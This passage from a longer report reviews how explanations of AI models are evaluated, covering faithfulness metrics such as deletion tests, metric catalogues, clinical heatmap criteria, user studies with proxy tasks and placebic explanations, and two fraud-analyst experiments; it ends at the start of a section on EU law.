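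To see whether a metric ranks methods consistently from one image to the next, Tomsett and colleagues used a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

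Different metrics also gave inconsistent results for the same heatmaps. For the four real methods, the correlation between the faithfulness metric and AOPC, with the most important pixels removed first, ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. The two metrics have the same purpose, and a GQM model could list them under the same question, but they evidently measured different things.

The low alphas are slightly weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. One heatmap method may really be better on frogs and another on ships, and an accurate metric would then rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores varied with image class. They also stress that they studied one model and one task, so their results show that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Either way, a developer learns little from a method's average score about whether to believe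 its heatmap for the next photograph.

Faithfulness results for tabular data, such as loan applications, have a similar problem. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that these results often change with the test settings. A reported difference between two explanation methods may therefore come from the evaluation rather than the explanations.

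### Scoring a metric without a true explanation

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for comparing metrics that evaluate explanations. Because there is no true explanation to check a metric against, the framework tests the metric for resilience to noise and reactivity to randomness. Resilience means that the metric's results should stay roughly the same after a minor disturbance, and reactivity means that they should change after a disruptive one. Evaluators can create both kinds of disturbance, so they know in advance how a good metric should respond.

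Suppose faint noise in the robin photograph changes heatmap A's deletion score from 0.325 to 0.330, and scrambling the model changes it to 0.600. Both results are good, because the score should change little with faint noise and a lot when the model is scrambled. If faint noise had also changed it to 0.600, the developer could not use the score to tell a good heatmap from a bad one.

The MetaQuantus test is more demanding than a check for repeatability, since a metric that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly repeatable but would fail on reactivity. Passing the test still doesn't establish construct validity. A metric that measured only how concentrated a heatmap is could pass without measuring faithfulness, because faint noise would barely change its score, while a scrambled model might well produce a more scattered heatmap and a clearly different score. MetaQuantus is therefore most useful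 for discarding metrics, or for choosing settings such as the fill, once someone has argued on other grounds that the metric fits the question.

### The case for deletion tests

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use deletion. The developer's question is about one particular model, and deletion tests that model directly by removing pixels and measuring how its output changes. Retraining tests a different model, while the pointing game compares the heatmap with a person's opinion. Deletion also needs little enough computation to run on every heatmap.

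Strange images are least of a problem at the start of a deletion test, when most of the photograph is intact. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, since insertion starts from a blank or blurred image that is far from the original. If two heatmaps are tested with the same fill, the damage it does might affect both equally, which would make the comparison fair even when the scores themselves mean little.

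That last hope is only partly justified. Wang and Wang ran a deletion test on a standard network and found that a random ranking of pixels beat Grad-CAM, probably because random removal scatters holes over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's ranking removes one compact region and leaves the rest readable. The shape of a heatmap thus affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* similarly notes that deletion gives better scores to heatmaps that pick out small areas sharply, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out ones.

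Some disagreement between the two tests is legitimate, however, because they measure different things. Velmurugan and colleagues imagine a company that wants to know whether the model could reach the same prediction without a certain feature, and whether the features in the explanation are enough to produce the prediction by themselves. Deletion addresses the first question and insertion the second. If the model can recognise a robin from either its head or its breast, each patch is sufficient but neither is necessary. A heatmap that highlights only the head could do well on insertion and badly on deletion, and both results would be correct.

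Deletion can therefore support the limited claim that, with a stated fill, removing the pixels this heatmap ranks highest harms this model's prediction more than removing other pixels does. The developer can write that claim into her question and set an interpretation rule to match. For instance, a heatmap passes if it beats both a random ranking and an edge detector with grey fill and again with blur. If the results differ between fills, she records the question as unanswered. If she uses the same rule to compare two heatmaps, neither heatmap wins in the robin example.

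### A catalogue of 41 groups of metrics

A developer who decides that deletion doesn't suit her question has many alternatives. Dembinsky and colleagues posted the first version of their VXAI review (short for "evaluation of explainable AI") in June 2025 and published the journal version in January 2026. They examined 1,459 publications, kept 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The review covers only metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants.

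They classify each group by the quality it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how far the evaluator has to interfere with the model or the data, which they call contextuality. The seven qualities are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity (similar cases get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation) and efficiency. The types of explanation are feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simple substitute models and text.

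| Level of interference | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Examine only the explanation and the input | 13 | Size of the explanation |
| Observe the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Whether a counterfactual changes the prediction |
| Change the input | 7 | Deletion test |
| Change the model | 6 | Retraining test; sanity checks with random weights |
| Use specially prepared data or models | 2 | Artificial images with a known right answer |

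The catalogue is a good filter for someone who starts from a question. The type of explanation goes in the object slot of the goal template, and the quality to be measured goes in the quality focus. Our developer would look for fidelity metrics that suit feature attributions. Since she wants to check the model she is about to release, she would stay within the first three levels. Dembinsky and colleagues note that only these levels give information about explanations in the setting where people will use them, while the last two suit researchers comparing methods in general.

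The filter still leaves many metrics. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and three more do so in part, and the group for deletion-style tests includes 75 publications. The classification also doesn't account for viewpoint, so a doctor and a developer who both chose "fidelity" would get the same list. Even after choosing a deletion-style test, the developer would still have to decide what to fill the deleted pixels with.

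She also could not find out from the catalogue what score is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few metrics have clear thresholds and researchers have not agreed on how to combine several scores into one. They recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with those of random or naive explanations. This is sound advice, but using more metrics makes conflicting results more likely, and the review did not test metrics against each other. In January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues still listed the conditions under which metrics agree or contradict each other as a question for future work.

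### Heatmaps for doctors

The order in which a team applies its metrics can matter as much as the choice. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines and evaluation of clinical explainable AI in medical image analysis*, propose five criteria for explanations that doctors will use:

1. **Understandability:** doctors can understand the form of the explanation without technical training.
2. **Clinical relevance:** the explanation fits the way doctors reason about a case.
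3. **Truthfulness:** the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, which this report calls faithfulness.
4. **Informative plausibility:** a doctor's judgement of how plausible the explanation looks helps her tell whether the model is right.
5. **Computational efficiency:** the explanation arrives quickly enough for clinical work.

A team uses the first two criteria to choose a form of explanation, such as a heatmap, and the other three to choose a technique for producing it. Jin and colleagues applied the guidelines to sixteen common heatmap techniques on two clinical tasks in which the model received several kinds of scan for each patient. They concluded that the techniques were not fit for clinical use because they failed the criteria of truthfulness and informative plausibility.

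The fourth criterion differs from asking doctors whether they like a heatmap. If a heatmap always highlighted the tumour, whatever parts of the image the model used, doctors would find it equally plausible whether the model was right or wrong, so their approval would not warn them of errors. A useful heatmap has to look wrong when the model is wrong, and it can only do that reliably if it is faithful.

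This is a good reason to require a technique to pass the truthfulness tests before doctors rate it. A team could run the computed tests first and reject any technique that fails, without taking up doctors' time. This also avoids the problem with the bank manager's average, since an attractive but unfaithful heatmap would be rejected however highly doctors might rate it.

Few teams appear to work this way. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), a companion study, examined 102 publications that proposed or applied explanation techniques for medical images. Of these, 35 per cent used computed metrics only, 8 per cent included a study with physicians, and only 5 per cent had both, so more than half had neither.

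Putting the computed test first seems to contradict Doshi-Velez and Kim, who thought such tests were most appropriate after experiments with people. The two positions are compatible if the team uses the test only to reject heatmaps. A heatmap that passes would be worth the doctors' attention, but the team would still have to find out whether it helps them.

The gate's reliability depends on its metric, however, and a faithful technique could fail because of an unsuitable fill. On a brain scan, a grey square might be unlike anything in the training data, or it might look like a lesion. The team would need a radiologist to say what a plausible scan without the highlighted region looks like before it could use the test to decide whether to consult other doctors.

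## Satisfaction and proxy tasks in experiments with a nutrition assistant

Whether an explanation helps people decide is a separate question from whether it is faithful. The bank in the loan example tested the first by comparing officers' decisions with and without explanations. Many researchers use a shortcut instead, either asking participants how much they like or trust the system or giving them a proxy task, often predicting what the AI will answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the results of both shortcuts with those of actual decisions.

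### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates.

The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and left participants to draw their own conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. For instance, one list named avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

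In the proxy task, the researchers told participants the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide. They analysed the answers of 183 people, who each saw examples as explanations for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. In the decision task, participants had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people included in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, which were again examples for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

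| Measure | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Version that more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Version that more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

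Participants' trust and preference ratings favoured the examples in the proxy task but the ingredient lists in the decision task, so a designer who relied on them would choose differently depending on the task. Accuracy in the proxy task would not help the designer choose, since participants predicted the AI's output correctly 64 per cent of the time with both.

Accuracy in the decision task gives a reason to prefer examples to ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, participants were right much more often with examples. When the AI was right, they scored 78 per cent with examples and 81 per cent with ingredient lists, which is not a significant difference. Overall accuracy was about 74 per cent with examples and 73 per cent with ingredient lists, which barely shows the benefit of examples because the AI was wrong on only one plate in four.

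The ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the version that helped people catch errors, while the ratings from the decision task favoured the other version. A designer could not have relied on this result, because participants in the proxy task never had to catch an error to make a good decision.

Explanations of either kind helped. Participants without the AI got 46 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Those who saw only its recommendations got 68 per cent, and those who also saw explanations got 74 per cent. But the AI alone got 75 per cent, so participants who saw explanations still did no better than the AI.

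Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. However, the participants were online workers judging photographs with little at stake, and the differences in average trust were small.

### Why the two tasks give different results

People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision from it. When they judge a plate for themselves, they focus on the food and can ignore the explanation, or glance at it and accept the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis.

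Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people in the decision task avoided the effort of checking the lists and relied on the AI instead. They add that people may have seen the AI as more competent because its explanations took more thought. This would explain both the higher trust and the missed errors, but the researchers did not measure how much attention participants paid to the explanations.

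A third study gives the idea some support. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as most participants in the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing users, also changes their behaviour. But the group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students, who may differ from online workers in other ways.

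### When a proxy task is still justified

A prediction task is the right measure when the stakeholder's question is about prediction. For example, if a factory wants its operators to know in advance when a robot will stop, evaluators can test this directly by asking them to predict its behaviour.

A proxy task can also help researchers reject weak explanations before running an expensive experiment. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that success at prediction may not carry over to the joint performance of people and AI, but calls such success "a minimal requirement". It argues that if explanations don't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

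This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the nutrition experiments suggest an exception. Pictures of similar plates may help someone judge the food without helping her predict the AI's answers, because the pictures contain information about the problem itself. A poor prediction score is therefore a weaker reason to reject this kind of explanation.

The main argument for proxy tasks is that they save time and money. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks take more of both and could slow innovation, and they call for quicker, cheaper methods that correctly predict the results of real use.

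Some researchers now save money by having language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. If a model can predict the answer from the input alone, its success doesn't show that the explanation helped. Researchers should therefore also test the model without the explanation.

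### Checking a proxy on a small sample

A designer can check a proxy by running both tasks on the same few explanation designs and comparing the rankings. Suppose she has five designs. The prediction task ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and a small decision experiment ranks them C, A, B, D, E. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

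Five designs make ten pairs. Eight pairs are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so τ = (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of five designs would agree at least this well about 12 per cent of the time, and the proxy task did not rank the best design first. The designer could decide beforehand to keep the proxy only if τ is at least 0.8 and both tasks rank the same design first. Unrelated rankings reach 0.8 about 4 per cent of the time.

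Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, used the same coefficient to compare computed scores with people's ratings, and found that the correlations stabilized with as few as 20 questions. The designer still needs enough participants and designs, because that figure covers only the number of cases. If 20 people each judge 20 cases with a design, its accuracy has a standard error of at least two percentage points, so the ranking of designs with similar accuracy could easily change. The check is therefore most informative when the designs differ a lot.

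The sample also has to include enough of the AI's mistakes to count them separately. An AI that is right 75 per cent of the time would make about five mistakes on 20 plates. Recruiting more participants is safer than adding mistakes, which could distort the test because people may stop trusting an AI that is often wrong.

A proxy that passes the check can become less valid later. Schuff and colleagues studied older question-answering systems on the public HotpotQA leaderboard. These systems answered questions from Wikipedia articles and gave the sentences that supported each answer as an explanation. The leaderboard ranked them by how well their answers and chosen sentences matched the ones people had marked as correct.

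Seventy-five crowd workers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the computed scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also declined over time, from moderately positive to low or even negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

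The evidence for a decline is thin because it comes from only ten real systems. The comparison also relied largely on people's opinions, such as whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and opinions like these were a poor guide in the nutrition experiments. Still, it makes sense to repeat the check after a team has spent a year optimizing its designs for the proxy.

### Satisfaction with an empty explanation

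A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether users' ratings could distinguish such explanations from actionable ones. They call an explanation actionable if it adds information about the underlying model that could improve understanding. This is broader than the sense used in the loan example.

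The 189 participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. All participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one. One group of 63 received no explanation, the second received placebic explanations and the third received actionable ones. For a person expected to live long, the placebic explanation was only that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that someone with a long life should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

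All participants then faced ten new scenarios without help. The average error was 2.52 years in the actionable group, 3.05 in the placebic group and 2.87 in the group without explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, which did no better than the group without explanations. The actionable group also earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than the group without explanations, but the difference in error between these two groups was not significant (p = 0.073).

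The placebic and actionable groups were about equally satisfied with the AI, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. A team that measured only satisfaction would have found no reason to prefer the actionable explanations, even though people learned from them.

However, the result depends partly on the wording of the questions. Two of the three statements about satisfaction were about enjoying the AI or working with it. Three other statements were about whether its explanations had helped, and for these the study could establish neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence. Participants who made smaller errors also tended to rate these three statements higher (r = −0.32 between rating and error). The study is therefore stronger evidence against using enjoyment to measure understanding than against using self-reports in general.

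Shymanski and colleagues removed the AI before the test, so they measured what people had learned. In their nutrition research, Buçinca and colleagues measured how well people decided while the AI was advising them. A tutoring program should help people learn, but a nutrition assistant that is always available may only need to help them decide well while they use it.

Placebic (empty) explanations are also useful as a control. If people do just as well with them as with real explanations, the content of the real ones is probably not what helps. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes this control alongside separate experiments on predicting a model's past performance, predicting its response to changed inputs, learning, and knowing when to distrust the model.

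### New questionnaires and validated ones

Researchers who ask for opinions often write their own questions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers describing 77 user studies. Only 19 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. Forty-six studies measured trust in the AI, 22 measured satisfaction with the explanation, and only 20 measured performance on the task. The figure for trust may be too high, because the reviewers used "trust" as a search term.

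Even a shared questionnaire didn't guarantee comparable results. Four papers used the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, but none used it in its original form. Two dropped one of the nine items, another kept only five and used a seven-point scale, and the fourth gave no details. If two such studies have conflicting results on whether explanations increase satisfaction, readers can't tell whether the users differed or only the questions did.

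Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*. They found a lack of validation and standardisation, and suggested developing validated questionnaires. A team that uses a validated questionnaire knows something about its reliability beforehand and can compare results with other people's. Opinions are also worth measuring for their own sake, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them.

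*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) presents a recent example, a scale designed for whole interactions, in which a user may ask several questions and receive several kinds of explanation. Its 18 statements cover learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment of the user's needs, and engagement. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 90.

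Thirteen XAI experts rated 32 candidate statements for relevance, and the researchers kept the 18 with the most support. Then 238 people rated either a good or a deliberately poor interaction with a course adviser or a welfare application system. The good interactions averaged 70.96 points and the poor ones 57.97. The statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha 0.96, where 0.7 is usually enough). When 35 participants repeated the test four weeks later, their new scores correlated with their first at 0.76.

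This is far more testing than most questionnaires in the field receive, but the results show some weaknesses. The experts' average agreement on relevance was 0.88, just below the expected 0.90, and they agreed unanimously on only four statements. The researchers went ahead, arguing that meeting one of the two standards is enough, although strictly the scale met neither. The answers also largely reflected a single overall impression, so a low score for usefulness may partly reflect dislike of the whole experience.

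Every item is a self-report, which is the most important limit for our question. One item states that the experience helped the user make more informed decisions, but participants in the pilot only watched videos of the interactions and imagined themselves as the user, so their answers could not be compared with decisions they had made. In the nutrition experiment, 68 per cent of participants found the AI more helpful when it listed ingredients, but they also accepted more of its mistakes with that version.

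## Fraud analysts and the same question under two experimental designs

Two studies gave professionals their usual work instead of relying on imagined users. An online retailer uses a model to score each card payment for fraud risk. Its system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and fraud analysts review the rest. Both studies tested whether explanations of the score help with this review. They used the same three analysts and the same explanation methods but reached different conclusions.

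### A sample in which half the payments were fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts approve or decline 1,300 past payments in three stages. For 200 payments the analysts saw only the payment details, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the other 900 they saw an explanation as well, with 300 payments for each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter (also for such models). Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

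The researchers selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
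| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster and less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the researchers' chosen threshold of 10 per cent). Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but not significantly. With samples of this size, each accuracy figure has a 90 per cent margin of error of about five or six points. Jesus and colleagues planned the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

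The ranking also depends on the share of frauds in the sample, because

accuracy = fraud share × share of frauds caught + (1 − fraud share) × share of legitimate payments approved

About 15 per cent of the payments that analysts normally review are fraudulent. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of legitimate payments in a sample with that fraud rate, their accuracy would have been 77.0 per cent with data alone, 72.1 with the score, 80.5 with LIME, 78.1 with TreeInterpreter and 79.5 with TreeSHAP. Data alone would have fallen from first place to fourth. This projection is rough because analysts may behave differently when fraud is rarer.

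### What the later experiment changed

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (first posted in 2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. The analysts reviewed payments they had not seen before.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
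| Fraudulent payments | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Percent dollar regret |
| Payments per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Control explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Questions after decisions | Only with explanations | In every condition |
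| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The irrelevant features included the last two digits of an internet address. Like placebic explanations, these controls show whether an explanation's content matters.

Percent dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it works out as

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

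Each legitimate payment counts as 4 times its value because the customer's future business is estimated at three times the present purchase. When an analyst declines such a payment, the retailer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value. An approved fraud costs more because the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract further fraud.

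Suppose analysts review 100 payments of 100 dollars each, 15 of them fraudulent, first without explanations and then, for a similar batch, with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments declined | 10 | 4 |
| Frauds approved | 5 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |
| Loss in dollars | 10 × 80 + 5 × 300 = 2,300 | 4 × 80 + 8 × 300 = 2,720 |
| Regret | 6.8% | 8.0% |

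The explanations reduce the number of mistakes from 15 to 12 but increase the loss by 420 dollars. If one of the approved frauds had been for 1,000 dollars instead of 100, regret would have been 15.9 per cent, but accuracy would still have been 88 per cent.

### How the conclusion changed

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
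| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

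This time the score made the analysts faster and raised their accuracy by about six points (p = 0.03). It had no appreciable effect on regret, because they caught about the same share of frauds as before.

Adding explanations to the score produced no significant difference in regret, accuracy or escalations, but it slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, as in the invented example, but neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations led to decisions of similar quality.

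The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with the real explanations than with the score alone or with the random and irrelevant explanations. They could evidently recognise a poor explanation, unlike the participants in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, who were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. But the analysts' confidence did not indicate whether their decisions were better.

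The times depend partly on Amarasinghe and colleagues' assumption that a senior analyst always decides an escalated case correctly but takes ten extra minutes. Averaged over all payments, this adds about 35 seconds per decision with data alone and 13 with the score. This difference accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appears to save. The assumption matters less for TreeSHAP, where it accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds.

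Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, and say the 2021 study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. This overstates the contrast, because Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. In the 2021 study, the score lowered analysts' accuracy and explanations seemed to recover some of the loss, while analysts were still faster than with data alone. In the later study, the score did not lower accuracy, and explanations only slowed analysts down.

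The change in the share of frauds cannot explain the score's better result, since the score still comes last when the 2021 figures are adjusted to 15 per cent. Chance, the option to escalate, or the analysts' earlier experience with the score may have contributed. In both studies the analysts saw data alone first, then the score, then explanations, so practice may also have affected the comparisons. Too much changed between the studies to tell how much each change mattered.

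### The two studies as GQM models

Neither study uses GQM by name, but both could have started from the goal of evaluating explanations by how well analysts review card payments.

| GQM element | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in practice | See whether analysts judge more payments correctly or decide faster | See whether the retailer loses less money or time |
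| Viewpoint | The analyst | The retailer |
| Context in practice | A balanced sample and two choices | The real mix of payments and three choices |
| Question | Do explanations improve performance over data alone or data with the score? | Do explanations improve performance over data with the score? |
| Metrics | Accuracy, error rates, seconds | Regret, seconds, escalations |
| Interpretation rule | A significant difference on a chosen measure | A significant difference on a chosen measure |
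| Answer | Faster than with data alone, no significant gain in accuracy | No gain in regret, and slower with two of the three methods |

The disagreement is hard to see because "performance" can refer to different measures. Accuracy gives equal weight to a $20 payment and a $2,000 one, and to a missed fraud and a legitimate customer wrongly declined. When Jesus and colleagues chose accuracy, they settled the purpose without having to state it, and their choice of a balanced sample settled part of the context. They also had no rule for combining speed with accuracy, so they reported that the score improved performance on one measure and worsened it on the other.

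Amarasinghe and colleagues made the retailer's purpose explicit, but they set the weights in the regret formula partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment. GQM would require them to set the weights before the experiment. They report that their findings were stable when they varied the weights, which makes the timing less of a concern. They also had no rule for how many seconds a given reduction in regret would be worth.

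*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to make such goals more precise. It defines a decision task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the value of each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. The two fraud experiments shared only the states, fraudulent or legitimate, so they posed different decision problems, and a method could help with one but not the other. A team that wrote all four items into its goal would notice this before collecting data.

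### Three analysts and the cost of asking them

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, although they were all the analysts available for this system. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned payments to conditions at random and used statistical models to adjust for differences between the analysts. These steps make the comparison fairer within this group, but they cannot show whether less experienced analysts would benefit. The study also used payments from only one retailer and only one model, and the analysts did not get the feedback on their decisions that they would get in normal work.

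The later study found no evidence that the explanations helped, but this does not show that they don't help. With 500 payments per condition, a difference in accuracy has a 90 per cent margin of error of about four percentage points. Regret is probably even harder to measure, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds and a few expensive ones can dominate the result.

Larger studies would take many hours of skilled work. Without the assumed ten-minute delays, the review times in the table total about 45 hours for the 3,500 payments, before any questionnaires or interviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose estimating the best possible gain before recruiting anyone. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the case data and the model's prediction learns nothing from an explanation computed from them. An explanation can therefore only help people use information they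 would otherwise overlook. The retailer could use past payments to estimate how much money an ideal decision-maker would save using the payment details, and skip the experiment if the amount is small.

### Later studies with professionals

Recent work with professionals has added few measurements of actual decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compares the same three stages as the fraud studies. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patient records without AI, with a recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. Accuracy improved slightly, but not significantly. One measure counted a dose as acceptable if it changed in the same direction as an expert panel's dose and was within 20 per cent of it. This measure has the same weakness as accuracy in the fraud study because it treats doses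 that are too high and too low alike, although their consequences for a patient can differ.

Other studies recorded only opinions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions and rated them on qualities such as trust, clarity and usefulness. Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP and often said its explanations matched their clinical experience. The fraud analysts' confidence suggests that such approval is not reliable evidence of better decisions.

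Explanations can help professionals in other settings. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) tested heatmaps with factory workers who inspected electronic products and radiologists who looked for lung lesions. Compared with AI without explanations, the heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7. The heatmaps may have helped because an inspector can look at a highlighted spot and see whether there is a defect, whereas a fraud analyst who learns that a billing address raised the score still has to work out whether the payment is genuine.

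Incentives are part of the context too. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans with help from an AI's predictions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination against non-white or female borrowers. The participants may not have been professional loan officers, but the result suggests that an experiment should reward people roughly as their jobs do.

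### Testing the parts and the whole

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue, like Speith and Langer, that testing a complete system gives little indication of why it failed. They separate the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the display that presents it, and the process of communicating it to the user. They recommend testing these parts separately, in groups and as a whole, and choosing the tests according to what each part is for. They compare this to the four levels of software testing.

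| Level of testing | Question for the fraud system | Evidence from the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Do the attributions match the model? | Not tested |
| Components together | Can analysts use the list of six features? | Ratings and interviews only |
| Whole system | Do analysts decide more correctly with explanations? | No significant gain over the score alone |
| Users' needs | Does the retailer lose less money or time? | No gain in regret; slower with two methods |

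The gap in the first row supports their argument. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 per cent of their listed features. The analysts may have ignored correct information or rightly ignored misleading information, and these problems need different fixes. The interviews also point to a problem with the display. The analysts wanted to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted an interface that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant details.

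Sokol and Vogt also claim that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation, such as a counterfactual, needs only algorithmic tests, because other researchers have already tested that type with people. The fraud case counts against this, since feature attributions were also an established type, and a retailer that relied on algorithmic tests would not have discovered that they slowed its analysts down. The claim also fits poorly with their own warning that results from user studies may not carry over to new settings. A more defensible approach is to reuse the algorithmic tests and repeat the user test whenever the task changes.

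They also recommend considering the quality of the model being explained, and this advice may matter most for this retailer. Analysts mainly see the payments about which the model is least certain. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an uncertain score may tell them little about whether a payment is fraudulent. The retailer should therefore check how well the model performs on those payments before looking for a better explanation method.

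## The right to an explanation in European Union law

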